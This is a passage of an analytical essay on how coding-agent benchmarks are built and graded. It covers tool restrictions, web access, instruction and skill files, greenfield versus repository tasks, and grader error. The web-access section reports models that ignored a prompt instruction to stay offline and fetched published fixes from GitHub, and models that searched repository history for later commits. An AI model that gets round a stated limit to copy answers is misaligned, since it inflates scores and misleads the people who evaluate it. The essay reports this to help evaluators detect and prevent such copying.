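Typed tools used to help a great deal. As Yang, Yu and Desell recount in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), SWE-agent, an early harness, gained 10.7 points on SWE-bench when its developers replaced a plain shell with tools designed for models. Its successor, mini-SWE-agent, now solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified with only a shell.

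In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced a harness's eight tools, including a shell, with the shell alone and kept the rest of the harness fixed. They ran three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model. The table gives the pass rate and the cost per task.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, all tools | SWE-bench Verified, shell only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, all tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1, shell only |
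|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 10.2% ($0.03) | 13.5% ($0.14) | 3.4% ($0.02) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 42.4% ($0.35) | 28.1% ($0.28) | 23.6% ($0.41) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 69.4% ($1.11) | 44.9% ($2.43) | 50.6% ($1.70) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 45.4% ($1.72) | 37.1% ($2.22) | 43.8% ($2.75) |

The largest Nemotron did slightly better with only a shell and cost about half as much on SWE-bench Verified. The smallest Nemotron lost most of its successes because it kept calling tools that no longer existed. These calls ended 66% of its shell-only trials on Terminal-Bench. Each figure comes from a single run. On Terminal-Bench, the largest Nemotron gained five tasks and Mistral gained six, but neither gain is significant.

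Fan and colleagues conclude that models with good shell skills can do without typed tools, but not every strong model can. Mistral had the highest score of the four models on SWE-bench Verified with all tools, but lost 23 points with only a shell. In a third of its shell-only trials, it never edited a file. The full tool set also included automatic error checks after each edit, so their absence may explain part of the loss. Mistral went from leading the largest Nemotron by 2.8 points with all tools to trailing it by 24 with only a shell.

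For the best current models, the choice of tools seems to affect cost more than pass rate. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 100 SWE-bench tasks and 93 computing tasks of their own, three times each. They compared the default tools with two restricted sets. One had a shell and tools for reading and searching files, but none for editing them. The other had a single tool that runs Python and shell code in a session that stays open between calls. Pass rates with the single tool were within 3 points of pass rates with the cheaper of the other two sets, and no difference was significant.

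On the computing tasks, the single tool cost 25% less than the cheapest alternative with Claude Code and 7% less with Codex, though the 7% could be chance. On SWE-bench, it cost 20% less with Codex, which combined several lookups in one script and trimmed long output before reading it. With Claude Code it cost 14% more, though this could also be chance. Claude had to write a script for every edit, and much of the extra cost came from tasks it failed.

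Liu and Han removed tools from Claude Code running an even stronger model, Claude Opus 5, on their 45 hard tasks. The model solved 35 or 36 tasks in each of three normal runs, 36 and 37 in two runs without the editing tools, and 34 in a run without the shell. The shell made surprisingly little difference, given that a model without one cannot run its code or any tests. Opus wrote about twice as much reasoning in that run, which may have partly made up for not being able to run tests. It may also have memorized some of the fixes. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) notes that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of contamination.

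Models don't always use the tools they have. Fan and colleagues gave their models a tool for retrieving old tool output that the harness had removed from the conversation. In more than half of the settings with this tool, no model called it, and it did not improve accuracy. A tool for keeping a written plan raised the smallest Nemotron's score on SWE-bench Verified by 11.6 points. For the largest Nemotron and Mistral, it cut costs by about 30% and left scores nearly unchanged.

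These experiments cover repairs and command-line jobs that need only a shell. A tool helps more when it provides something the task requires but the container lacks. On ProgramBench, for example, a system that couldn't run the original program would have nothing to copy. *BeyondSWE* (2026) collects repository tasks that depend on knowledge from outside the repository, and adds search to a controlled harness to study when search helps.

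Most of the evidence on connections to outside services, such as Google Drive or Salesforce, comes from companies. Several report that a model uses 98 to 99% fewer tokens if it writes code to call such services instead of calling each one as a separate tool. According to Yang and colleagues, none of these reports includes a coding benchmark.

### When the fix is on the web

Developers often look things up, and both Codex and Claude Code can search the web. A benchmark without internet access will understate what a system can do on any task that requires online information, such as the manual for a recently released library. But most repository benchmarks use public bug reports, so the maintainers' fix is usually online too, and a system with internet access could find it.

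Liu and Han's DeepSeek and Qwen trials at first had web access, and the only safeguard was an instruction in the prompt to stay offline. In 312 of 439 trials (71%), the model fetched the published fix from GitHub. Of those trials, 96% passed, compared with 71% of the trials that never used the network. If the two groups were otherwise alike, fetching the fix would have inflated the overall score by about 18 points (a 25-point advantage in 71% of trials). This is a rough estimate, because the groups may well have differed in difficulty. Liu and Han discarded the results and blocked network access.

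Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 trials. Open web access therefore distorts rankings as well as scores, because it favors models that look for the answer.

Systems have also found existing solutions in other evaluations. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), five configurations attempted repository-based game programming tasks with and without internet access. With access, four of the five retrieved the original source code, and manual checks found direct copying. According to *Coding or Cheating?*, Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, found that one frontier model had retrieved the existing fix in most of its successful trials. The model's score fell substantially once Cursor blocked access to the web and the version history.

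By contrast, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, left web access on for four coding agents, checked the trials by hand and found no cheating. Fewer than 1% of tool calls used the web. Their models were older and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and one from the Qwen family. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a new model will or won't cheat, and have to check each one.

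### Keeping the answer out

The most common remedy is to block the network, but this has side effects. Liu and Han had to drop eight tasks whose tests call a public web service, and OpenCode's search tools failed until they installed a program that OpenCode normally downloads at first use. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a strict ban on web retrieval and acknowledges that the ban hides links and images that belong to some bug reports. Some setups can't run offline. *SWE Atlas* (2026) gave its agents internet access because its cloud setup required it, and recommends disabling access in future versions.

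An offline container can still hold the answer in its version history. *Coding or Cheating?* quotes a model that recalled an existing fix in the video software FFmpeg. The model discovered that it had no network access, searched the local repository for later commits (saved changes), found none, and only then worked out a fix from the code. Such searches succeed on other benchmarks. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the public containers of SWE-Bench Pro include commits made after the bug report, which ordinary version-control commands can show. Readers of any SWE-Bench Pro scores, including those of the combined systems described earlier, need to know whether the evaluators removed these commits.

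Repositories are easy to clean. Yang and colleagues replace the history with a single commit of the current files, delete every log and reference that points to another version, and purge what is left.

An evaluator could filter web access by blocking GitHub and allowing documentation sites, but copies of popular code exist in many places. Even the official package index is a risk, because a newer release of the same library contains the fix. Filters on commands have similar gaps. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* counts a successful trial as failed if the model used either of two commands that display version history. This rule misses other commands that reveal the same information, and it penalises a model that consulted old commits for a legitimate reason.

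A frozen copy of documentation could be a good compromise. The builder would save manuals and library versions as they stood on the day of the bug report and serve them from inside the container. The system could then look up how a library works, but not a fix that didn't exist yet. The pages would also be the same in every trial. But the builder has to guess which pages a developer would want, and leaving out a useful page lowers the score.

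Full web access is safe with private or newly written tasks, as long as nobody has published a solution. Rewriting a public task's description isn't enough. Experts rewrote the task descriptions for *SWE Atlas*, but the reference code is still public. In Liu and Han's audit, models fetched a fix in 312 trials but cited the number of the original issue or pull request in only 152 of them, so probably many models can find a fix without that number.

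Private tasks also allow evaluators to measure how much the web really helps. On any set of tasks,

$$S_{\text{open}} - S_{\text{sealed}} = \text{gain from legitimate lookup} + \text{gain from copying}$$

Web access can raise a coding system's score by making the system more capable or by letting it find a published solution. On public tasks, nobody can separate these two gains without reading the trials. On tasks with no published solution, the second gain is zero, so the difference between scores with and without web access shows what it adds to capability.

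### Instruction files for a repository

More than 60,000 public repositories contain an AGENTS.md or similar file, with guidance for coding agents on how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. The harness puts the file into the model's context at the start of each task. A benchmark built from older repositories has no such files.

Gloaguen and colleagues built a set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written a project guidance file. They ran each agent once with the developers' file, once with a file the agent had generated itself, and once with no file. They also tested generated files on 300 older SWE-bench tasks.

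The developers' files raised the average pass rate by 2.4 points, which could be chance (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered it by 2 points on the new tasks and 0.5 on the old ones, which could also be chance. The difference between the two kinds of file was statistically significant (p = 0.038). Generated files raised costs by 20 to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

The agents did follow the instructions in the files. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the higher cost. But overviews of the codebase, which are common in such files, didn't help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

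*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller test with the network blocked. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, three times each under three conditions.

| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| AGENTS.md always in context | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Documentation files to read on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of the differences is significant, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Khatri calculates that it would have detected a 30-point difference only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. In one failed trial, the task called for refreshing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri attributes such near misses to poor design choices or mistakes, which an instruction file would not have prevented.

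One file, which included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes, did seem to save time. With this warning, Claude Code ran the full suite less often and finished about a quarter faster. The result comes from five tasks in one project, and Khatri found it only after looking through the data.

Both studies measured success with hidden tests, which seldom check whether code follows a project's conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model rewrite every task description into a detailed specification, which may have supplied some of what a developer would otherwise put in AGENTS.md. The results show that these files add little to the pass rate on well-specified tasks, but they are weaker evidence about whether the files make code easier for maintainers to accept.

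### Skill files

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of work, sometimes with scripts, templates and examples. The model sees a short description of each skill and selects which to open. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help on 87 tasks in eight fields, including 16 software engineering tasks. Each of 18 combinations of model and harness ran three times on each task, with and without skills from human contributors.

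Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and in software engineering from 37.6% to 49.2%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. A few tasks improved far more. The pass rate rose from 0% to 81.5% on an intrusion-detection task and from 1.9% to 94.4% on a task about replaying a cache.

These gains are much larger than those from AGENTS.md, probably partly because skills contain a different kind of information. A model can work out how a repository is organised by reading it, but it can't easily work out a specialist procedure or the quirks of a data format. The gains are also larger because Li and colleagues' reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the average gain of 16.6 points overstates what skills would add to an arbitrary task.

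Short and medium-length skills added 19.0 and 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones added only 0.7. Skills lowered the score on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they prescribed a heavier method than the task needed.

A developer with a large collection of skills may also gain less. Agents usually found the right skills in Li and colleagues' setup, but *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance dropped substantially when the agent had to decide which skills to load, and dropped further when irrelevant skills from a collection of 34,000 were mixed in.

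Skills can spoil a measurement if they contain the answer. Li and colleagues required contributors to write skills independently of the tasks, and software rejected any skill with file names, numbers or commands specific to a task's solution. Guidance is still hard to separate from answers, because some of the most useful skills described the exact output format that the grader checks.

### Guidance from experts and guidance from models

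Guidance written by people and guidance written by a model have had opposite effects on the pass rate. The table shows the change in points compared with no guidance.

| Test | Written by people | Written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md, 138 new tasks, four agents | +2.4 | −2 |
| Skills, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Skills, Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Skills, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

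Li and colleagues found several reasons why model-written skills lowered scores. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, sometimes it wrote them instead of working on the task, and sometimes the skills contained wrong guidance, stated confidently. The size of the loss is uncertain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that an earlier edition of SkillsBench found a loss of only 1.3 points.

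Models can write good guidance if they can improve it. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a score of 60.7% on SkillsBench with skills from an automatic optimisation method, compared with 56.4% with human-written skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with skills the model wrote itself without optimisation. The optimised skills are specific to each task, so they would amount to practice on the test if the method used feedback from graded attempts at the test tasks.

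A single benchmark score "with guidance" would average these two effects, so it would not measure either one. The two kinds of guidance also belong to different parts of the function $S$. A file written by an expert is part of the context $c$, so a high score reflects the expert's knowledge as well as the system's ability. A file written by the system is part of the system's own work, so the tokens spent on it count toward the budget $b$. An AGENTS.md file serves every later task in the same repository, so the tokens spent writing it, averaged per task, depend on how many tasks share it.

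## Empty projects, existing repositories and long series of changes

The starting code is part of the context $c$, but changing it also changes the task. In an empty directory, a system has to design a program and keep working until it is finished. In an existing repository, the system has to find where to make the change, match the surrounding code and avoid breaking anything. In a series of requests that build on each other, early choices make later work easier or harder.

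### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

In *ProgramBench*, the benchmark on which Cohere tested its agent teams, a system starts from an empty directory and must recreate an existing program. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) compiled 200 open-source programs and removed their source code and tests. The system can run the original program and read its user documentation, but it has no internet access. It chooses the programming language, file layout and internal structure. The originals range from 212 lines to more than two million, with a median of 8,635, and include the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg.

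To build the hidden tests, an AI agent ran each original program on many inputs and recorded the program's behaviour. The agent also tracked which lines of code its tests had executed, and wrote more tests for the lines they had missed. The researchers discarded any test that the original program did not pass reliably or that a dummy program could pass. In a sample of 100 projects, the hidden tests executed 80% of the code on average, compared with 57% for the developers' own tests. The hidden tests check only behaviour, so a Python version of a Go program can pass.

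In May 2026, none of nine models passed every test on any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. This result is partly due to how strict it is to require every test to pass. The median task has 770 tests, and a program with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each one would pass them all only 46% of the time. The average share of tests passed is a less strict measure, and a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent scored 52 to 58% on it in Cohere's study. Yang, Lieret and colleagues warn that this share does not reliably match how much of a program works, since one failed test can point to a fundamental fault.

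The models differed greatly in how long they kept working. GPT 5.4 averaged 16 calls and 33 cents per task, and wrote nearly all its code in one turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 calls and $27. The systems were allowed 1,000 steps and six hours but submitted voluntarily in 98% of trials, so the researchers conclude that the limits did not restrict their performance. However, the models stopped while their programs were still failing tests, although they could have kept comparing them with the original. Stopping early may therefore account for some of the shortfall, which would help explain why phased instructions raised a single agent's score in Cohere's study.

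The designs also differed from the originals. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the median original. The models wrote far fewer functions, and longer ones. This doesn't lower their ProgramBench scores, because the benchmark doesn't include changes to the finished program.

A model might score well on a famous program by reproducing source code it has memorised. When the researchers required a different language from the one used in the original program, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored lower, but all three GPT models improved by about 4 points. The GPT gains are hard to explain if those models were reproducing memorised code. The Opus models may have scored lower because they could no longer rely on memorised code or because they are less skilled in the second language.

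Scores on this kind of task have risen fast. In October 2026, OpenAI published MultiLangBench, in which a model must build a SQLite-compatible database engine from scratch in each of 20 programming languages. GPT-6 Astra passed 87.4% of the tests on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 26.8%, according to *OpenAI 增强 AI 模型攻克冷门编程语言，COBOL 迁移准确率飙至 97.9%*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI tested its own models, and the benchmark covers only one program. Still, Astra passed 72.1% of the tests in COBOL, an old business language with little public code, so it probably did not copy a memorized solution.

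### A change inside 17 million lines

Snowflake, a cloud data company, built a benchmark called SnowPR from 65 changes that its engineers had reviewed and merged. All but three come from one monorepo, a repository that holds many of a company's projects. Excluding tests, the monorepo has 17 million lines of code, mostly in Java and C++, which is 39 times as many as the average SWE-bench repository. The system being tested receives a description of what to build and the code as it was before the change, with no later history.

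Much of the work is reading code. The files that a task changes are a median of nine folders deep. In 34 tasks the engineers' change touches at least two modules, and in 33 the graded test is in a different module from the code. The average change covers 4 files and 262 lines, compared with 1.7 files and 33 lines in SWE-bench.

Across the 65 tasks, 2,890 test cases check that existing behaviour still works and 676 check the new behaviour. In 39 tasks, the tests start their own copy of the database that holds Snowflake's metadata, so they can check, for example, which version of a table a query may see while other transactions are being saved.

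Changes that span Java and C++ passed 55% of trials, compared with 80% for changes in Java alone. Some of the gap may arise because code in the two languages has to handle the data passed between them consistently, but such changes may also be larger or harder in other ways. The 55% probably comes from few tasks, since only two of the 65 belong to a product area that spans both languages, although tasks in other areas may also involve both.

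Snowflake also used SnowPR to compare harnesses, running Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Cursor and two modes of its own product, Cortex Code. Cortex Code's "code mode" gives the model separate tools for files, the shell and code search. Its "REM mode" has a single tool that runs Python, in which file, shell, search and database operations are ordinary functions. REM mode matched the pass rates of the other three at the lowest cost. It solved 62 of the 65 tasks in at least one of three trials, the most of any system. With the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, it passed more trials than Claude Code, at 24 cents per trial.

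These results agree with the earlier experiments on tools, in which a single Python tool mostly changed costs and left pass rates about the same. However, Snowflake sells Cortex Code and uses SnowPR to test it during development, so REM mode may suit these 65 tasks better than other tasks. Customers cannot yet use REM mode, which makes it difficult to check the results independently.

SnowPR's selection of tasks also affects how to read its scores. In the largest round, rules narrowed one month's 13,965 merged changes to 4,218. A model then ranked these by difficulty and by how well tests could grade them, AI agents inspected 384 of the top candidates, and 84 went on to human reviewers. The tasks are therefore harder than the company's typical change, but also easier to specify and test.

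### Requests that gave users trouble

CoDesignBench, from researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities, draws its tasks from what people typed to coding agents, whereas SnowPR's tasks describe work that engineers had already finished. The news site Arab 48 reports that the researchers collected 37,463 distinct requests from 26,314 real sessions. They looked for signs of trouble, such as a user rephrasing a request several times or undoing the agent's edits by hand. Experts selected 273 tasks from these cases and wrote 2,331 hidden acceptance criteria.

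The grading system opens the changed application in a browser and inspects the code. A separate check then looks for features that appear to work but do nothing.

| Model | Criteria met, average | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.9% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.1% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 65.3% | 16.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.9% | 15.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 51.1% | 6.6% |

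Most of the gap between the two columns arises because a complete task must meet every criterion, and tasks have 8.5 criteria on average. If Astra had an independent 69.9% chance of meeting each one, it would complete only about 5% of the tasks. It completed five times as many, so its failures must cluster, with some tasks entirely right and others missing several criteria. The choice of column also affects comparisons between models. Astra leads Opus 5 by 3.8 points on criteria and by 8.1 points on complete tasks.

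The tasks are either local edits, which may include instructions in images, audio or video, or edits that require coordinated changes across a repository. Astra completed 41% of the local edits and 17.9% of the repository-wide edits. All ten models scored lower on tasks that required three or four kinds of change than on tasks that required one or two.

The harness mattered more here than in most of the repository studies. On the repository edits, Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion parameters scored 0.560 in Qwen Code, its maker's harness, and 0.749 in OpenCode.

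These figures don't estimate how often coding agents satisfy users, because the researchers deliberately chose requests that had gone badly. The systems also could not ask what the user meant, even when one reply could have clarified the request, so the figures don't reflect how good a system is at asking questions.

### Living with earlier choices

Requests often arrive in pieces. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* examined 4,782 sessions of software engineers who used development tools from JetBrains, and a third of the sessions contained at least three user messages.<br>

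The JetBrains study (2026) concludes that no benchmark is realistic for every use, and that builders should first measure how their intended users work. Users can add requirements in later messages. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), 34 of 242 tasks taken from real sessions continued in a later session, and an audit of nine later sessions found further requirements in each.

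Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, tested what happens when an agent has to keep extending its own code. Their 36 problems have between three and eight stages, called checkpoints, for a total of 196. One problem asks for a program that searches source code:

1. Search Python files for exact text or simple patterns.
2. Add support for JavaScript and C++.
3. Match patterns in the structure of the code.
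4. Add rules for selecting matches and fixing them automatically.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

At each checkpoint the agent receives the new specification and the files it left behind, but not the earlier conversation or any test results. An agent that built Python-specific logic into the first version has to rewrite it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth, while one that wrote a general interface for languages only has to extend it.

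Errors carry forward because the tests from every earlier checkpoint run again. Suppose the first version numbers lines from zero when the specification numbers them from one. If the agent never notices, it fails all five checkpoints, even if every later feature works. The benchmark therefore reports three scores. The strict score requires every test to pass, the isolated score leaves out tests from earlier checkpoints, and the core score counts only the behaviour that the specification states or shows.

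| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% |

No model completed a whole problem. GPT 5.5 passed 29 of the 196 checkpoints outright. It failed 65 on core behaviour and 76 on error handling or less obvious cases of the new features. The remaining 26, about one in six of the failures, failed only tests from earlier checkpoints. Some of these came from mistakes the agent had never fixed, and others may have come from later edits that broke working features. Early choices may also have contributed to the other failures by making new features harder to add.

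Long series produce low strict scores even when the agent's ability stays constant. If an agent gets each request right with probability $p$ and never repairs a mistake, the probability that its code is fully correct after $k$ requests is $p^k$. For $p = 0.9$, that is 43% after eight requests and 12% after twenty. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) uses chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real Python projects, and the agent starts each request from the code it has produced so far. The developers' own patches must pass every hidden test in a chain, which rules out contradictory requirements.

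Orlanski and colleagues also measured whether the code itself got worse. They give each function $f$ a mass based on its cyclomatic complexity $CC(f)$, which counts the independent paths through it, and its number of lines $L(f)$:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f)\sqrt{L(f)}, \qquad \text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,CC(f) > 10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_f \text{mass}(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions. It rose in 77% of the agents' trials. In one trial, Opus 4.7 kept adding option handling to the main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. Average erosion was 0.68 for the agents' code and 0.34 for 473 human-run Python repositories, where it rose over time in only 53% of them. The comparison is imperfect because the agents changed nearly 30% of the lines on average even at late checkpoints, while most updates to a mature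 project are probably much smaller.

The share of checkpoints with correct core behaviour fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. The eroding code may be responsible, but later checkpoints may also require harder features, and no trial separated the two explanations by starting a late checkpoint from clean code. The experiment with better prompts doesn't separate them either. When told to avoid redundant and overcomplicated code, GPT 5.5 produced much cleaner programs, with erosion of 0.21 instead of 0.49, but its strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Part of that fall may be luck, because the baseline figure is the best of GPT 5.5's ordinary runs. Even so, cleaner code did not bring a visible gain in correctness within eight checkpoints.

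### Does an empty codebase understate capability?

The commenter who objected to METR's time horizons thought that surrounding code helps, and SnowPR seems to offer the best support for this. Its systems worked with the context that Snowflake maintains for coding agents, including skills, and Opus 5 solved 62 of 65 tasks. No model in the original ProgramBench study solved any. But the typical SnowPR change is 262 lines, while the typical original program in ProgramBench is over 8,000. Opus 5 is also newer than any model in that study, and it had three attempts at each task. Any of these differences could produce a large gap even if the surrounding code didn't help.

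The stronger argument for the claim is that existing code contains working examples, helper functions and tests that a system would otherwise have to invent. METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers showed that people benefit greatly from knowing a codebase, though AGENTS.md files have so far helped agents much less.

Several results point the other way. SlopCodeBench's core scores were highest at the first checkpoint, when the directory was empty, and fell as code accumulated. However, the agents had written that code themselves, and a codebase prepared by skilled developers might have helped them. On CoDesignBench, edits that reached across a repository succeeded less than half as often as local ones. GPT-6 Astra passed 87.4% of MultiLangBench's tests when starting from an empty project and met 69.9% of the criteria on CoDesignBench's existing applications, but the two sets of tasks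 also differ in most other ways.

Surrounding code can therefore both supply information and add ways to fail. Testing in an empty project will understate capability on features that could reuse a lot of existing code, and overstate it on features that must work with many other parts. None of these benchmarks measures which effect is larger on the same work.

Subtracting one benchmark's score from another's would not measure it either, because the scores count different things:

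| Benchmark | Starting point | What counts as a success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | empty directory and a program to copy | one trial passes every test | 0% of tasks (nine models, May 2026) |
| SnowPR | private code of 17 million lines | one of three trials passes every new and old test | 95% of tasks (Claude Opus 5) |
| CoDesignBench | existing applications | every acceptance criterion met | 26.4% of tasks (GPT-6 Astra) |
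| SlopCodeBench | empty directory, then the agent's own code | every test so far passes | 14.8% of checkpoints (GPT 5.5) |

When selecting tasks, CoDesignBench kept requests that had frustrated users, while SnowPR kept changes that a written description could fully specify. Because of this difference, a model could score 95% on one benchmark and 26% on the other without being better in general at the kind of work where it scored higher.

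### Requesting the same feature twice

In a controlled comparison, a system would build the same feature in an existing project and in an empty directory, with the same model, harness, tools and budget. The feature might be a command that reads a log file and prints a summary in a fixed format, and the existing project would already have code for reading logs. The specification would describe only the command's outward behaviour, so the same hidden tests could grade both versions.

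Let $F$ mean that the new feature passes its tests, and $R$ that everything old still works. The comparison then yields two quantities:

$$\text{help from the code} = P(F \mid \text{repository}) - P(F \mid \text{empty})$$

$$\text{loss from breakage} = P(F \mid \text{repository}) - P(F \text{ and } R \mid \text{repository})$$

The first can be negative, if searching the repository and fitting new code into it take more work than the existing code saves. An ordinary repository benchmark reports only $P(F \text{ and } R \mid \text{repository})$. Comparing that figure with a score from an empty project would mix the two quantities, since an empty project has nothing to break. SlopCodeBench already separates the second for code that agents wrote themselves. For GPT 5.5, it is 13.3 points, the difference between the isolated and strict scores.

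Having both kinds of task in one benchmark is not enough. *ProductWebBench* (2026) contains 320 changes to existing websites and 80 sites to build in 5 to 14 steps, and describes the second group as a long-horizon test "rather than an easy control" for the first. *VibeSWEBench* comes closer because it has both new construction and feature changes in the same two backend projects, but it does not include the same feature under both conditions.

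The commenter's claim concerns a codebase prepared for agents, so testing it requires a third condition. An experiment could use the same repository twice, once as it is and once with clear documentation, fast tests and an instruction file. For series of changes, the corresponding experiment would have the agent start a late checkpoint from its own code and, separately, from a well-designed solution with identical behaviour. If the agent did equally well from both, the erosion that Orlanski and colleagues measured would not explain the falling scores.

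Such an experiment would need many features, probably roughly as many as the 120 to 200 tasks that Khatri calculated for instruction files. Expressing the result as a time horizon would also require human completion times for each condition.

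## How the work is graded

The grader $g$ decides which trials count as successes, so a score is only as accurate as the grader. Dan and colleagues, whose SWE-Bench Pro V2 is a repaired version of a popular benchmark, call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. Real graders make both kinds of error. Let $p$ be the share of trials that end in a correct solution, $r$ the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects, and $w$ the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The recorded score is then

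$$S = p(1-r) + (1-p)w$$

When the grader rejects correct solutions, the score drops but is still a lower bound on frontier capability. Accepting wrong solutions raises the score, possibly above what frontier systems can do.

Grading errors also matter more as systems improve. If $r$ and $w$ are both 5%, correct solutions make up 5% of the recorded failures for a system that is right half the time, and 50% for a system that is right 95% of the time.

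### Four ways to grade a patch

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task in which hidden tests reject correct work. A user of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, opened an issue asking for its diagrams to show type hints. The maintainers' fix included a new function, `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. The issue never mentions the name, so a working solution that names the function something else fails before the tests check any behaviour.

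Tests can also be too weak. Dan and colleagues found a task that asked for a new cache in Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The tests covered only error handling, so a cache that stored nothing would have passed.

A rubric is a list of written criteria, and a model can judge whether a patch meets them. Rubrics can cover qualities that tests don't measure, such as readability. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task that asked for a single function to print all of a program's warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but the patch failed because it broke a mandatory criterion. The criterion matters in practice because if someone later changed where the function prints, the remaining lines would still go to the old place. Whether the grader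 rejected a correct solution depends on whether "correct" includes being easy to change later.

Model judges also accept faulty work. In TeamBench, small Verifier models approved about half of the failing submissions on which they gave a verdict.

Human reviewers disagree with each other and with their own projects' past decisions. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches without knowing that their projects had already merged them, and accepted only 68%. METR also showed maintainers a few patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the hidden tests, and they accepted such a patch for one issue. METR counts this as a case where the tests were wrong, but the maintainer may have overlooked a bug, since reviewers could not run tests.

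The fourth method compares the patch with a reference solution. The web framework Django once allowed usernames that ended in a line break, and the maintainers fixed this by changing the end of the same pattern in two places. A patch that changed only one of them would look almost the same as the reference but leave half of the bug. A separate check for line breaks would work but share almost no text with the reference. Comparing text is more useful for detecting copying, which the SWE-bench team used it for in November 2025. ProgramBench compares behaviour instead of text, but it penalises a system that corrects a bug in the original program.

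### OpenAI's two audits

In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, which it had created in 2024. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and another team checked every fault they reported.

At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description left out, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, the tests required features that the description didn't mention. For example, the maintainers of the mathematics library SymPy resolved three issues with one fix, but the task described only one of them, so models fixed that issue and failed the tests for the other two. A further 5.1% had other faults.

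These rates don't apply to the whole benchmark, because faulty tests are more likely among tasks that a strong model fails. About 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) are faulty, still well above the 5 to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated. If the rest are sound, a system that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%.

A model that has memorised the maintainers' fix can score higher than that, because it can pass tests that depend on the fix's wording. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly which Django version introduced it. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt three models about the benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new code and the exact line numbers of a fix from the task's ID alone.

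OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The pass rate of frontier models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks are broken.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated them by running tests and reading the repositories, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. The faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes.

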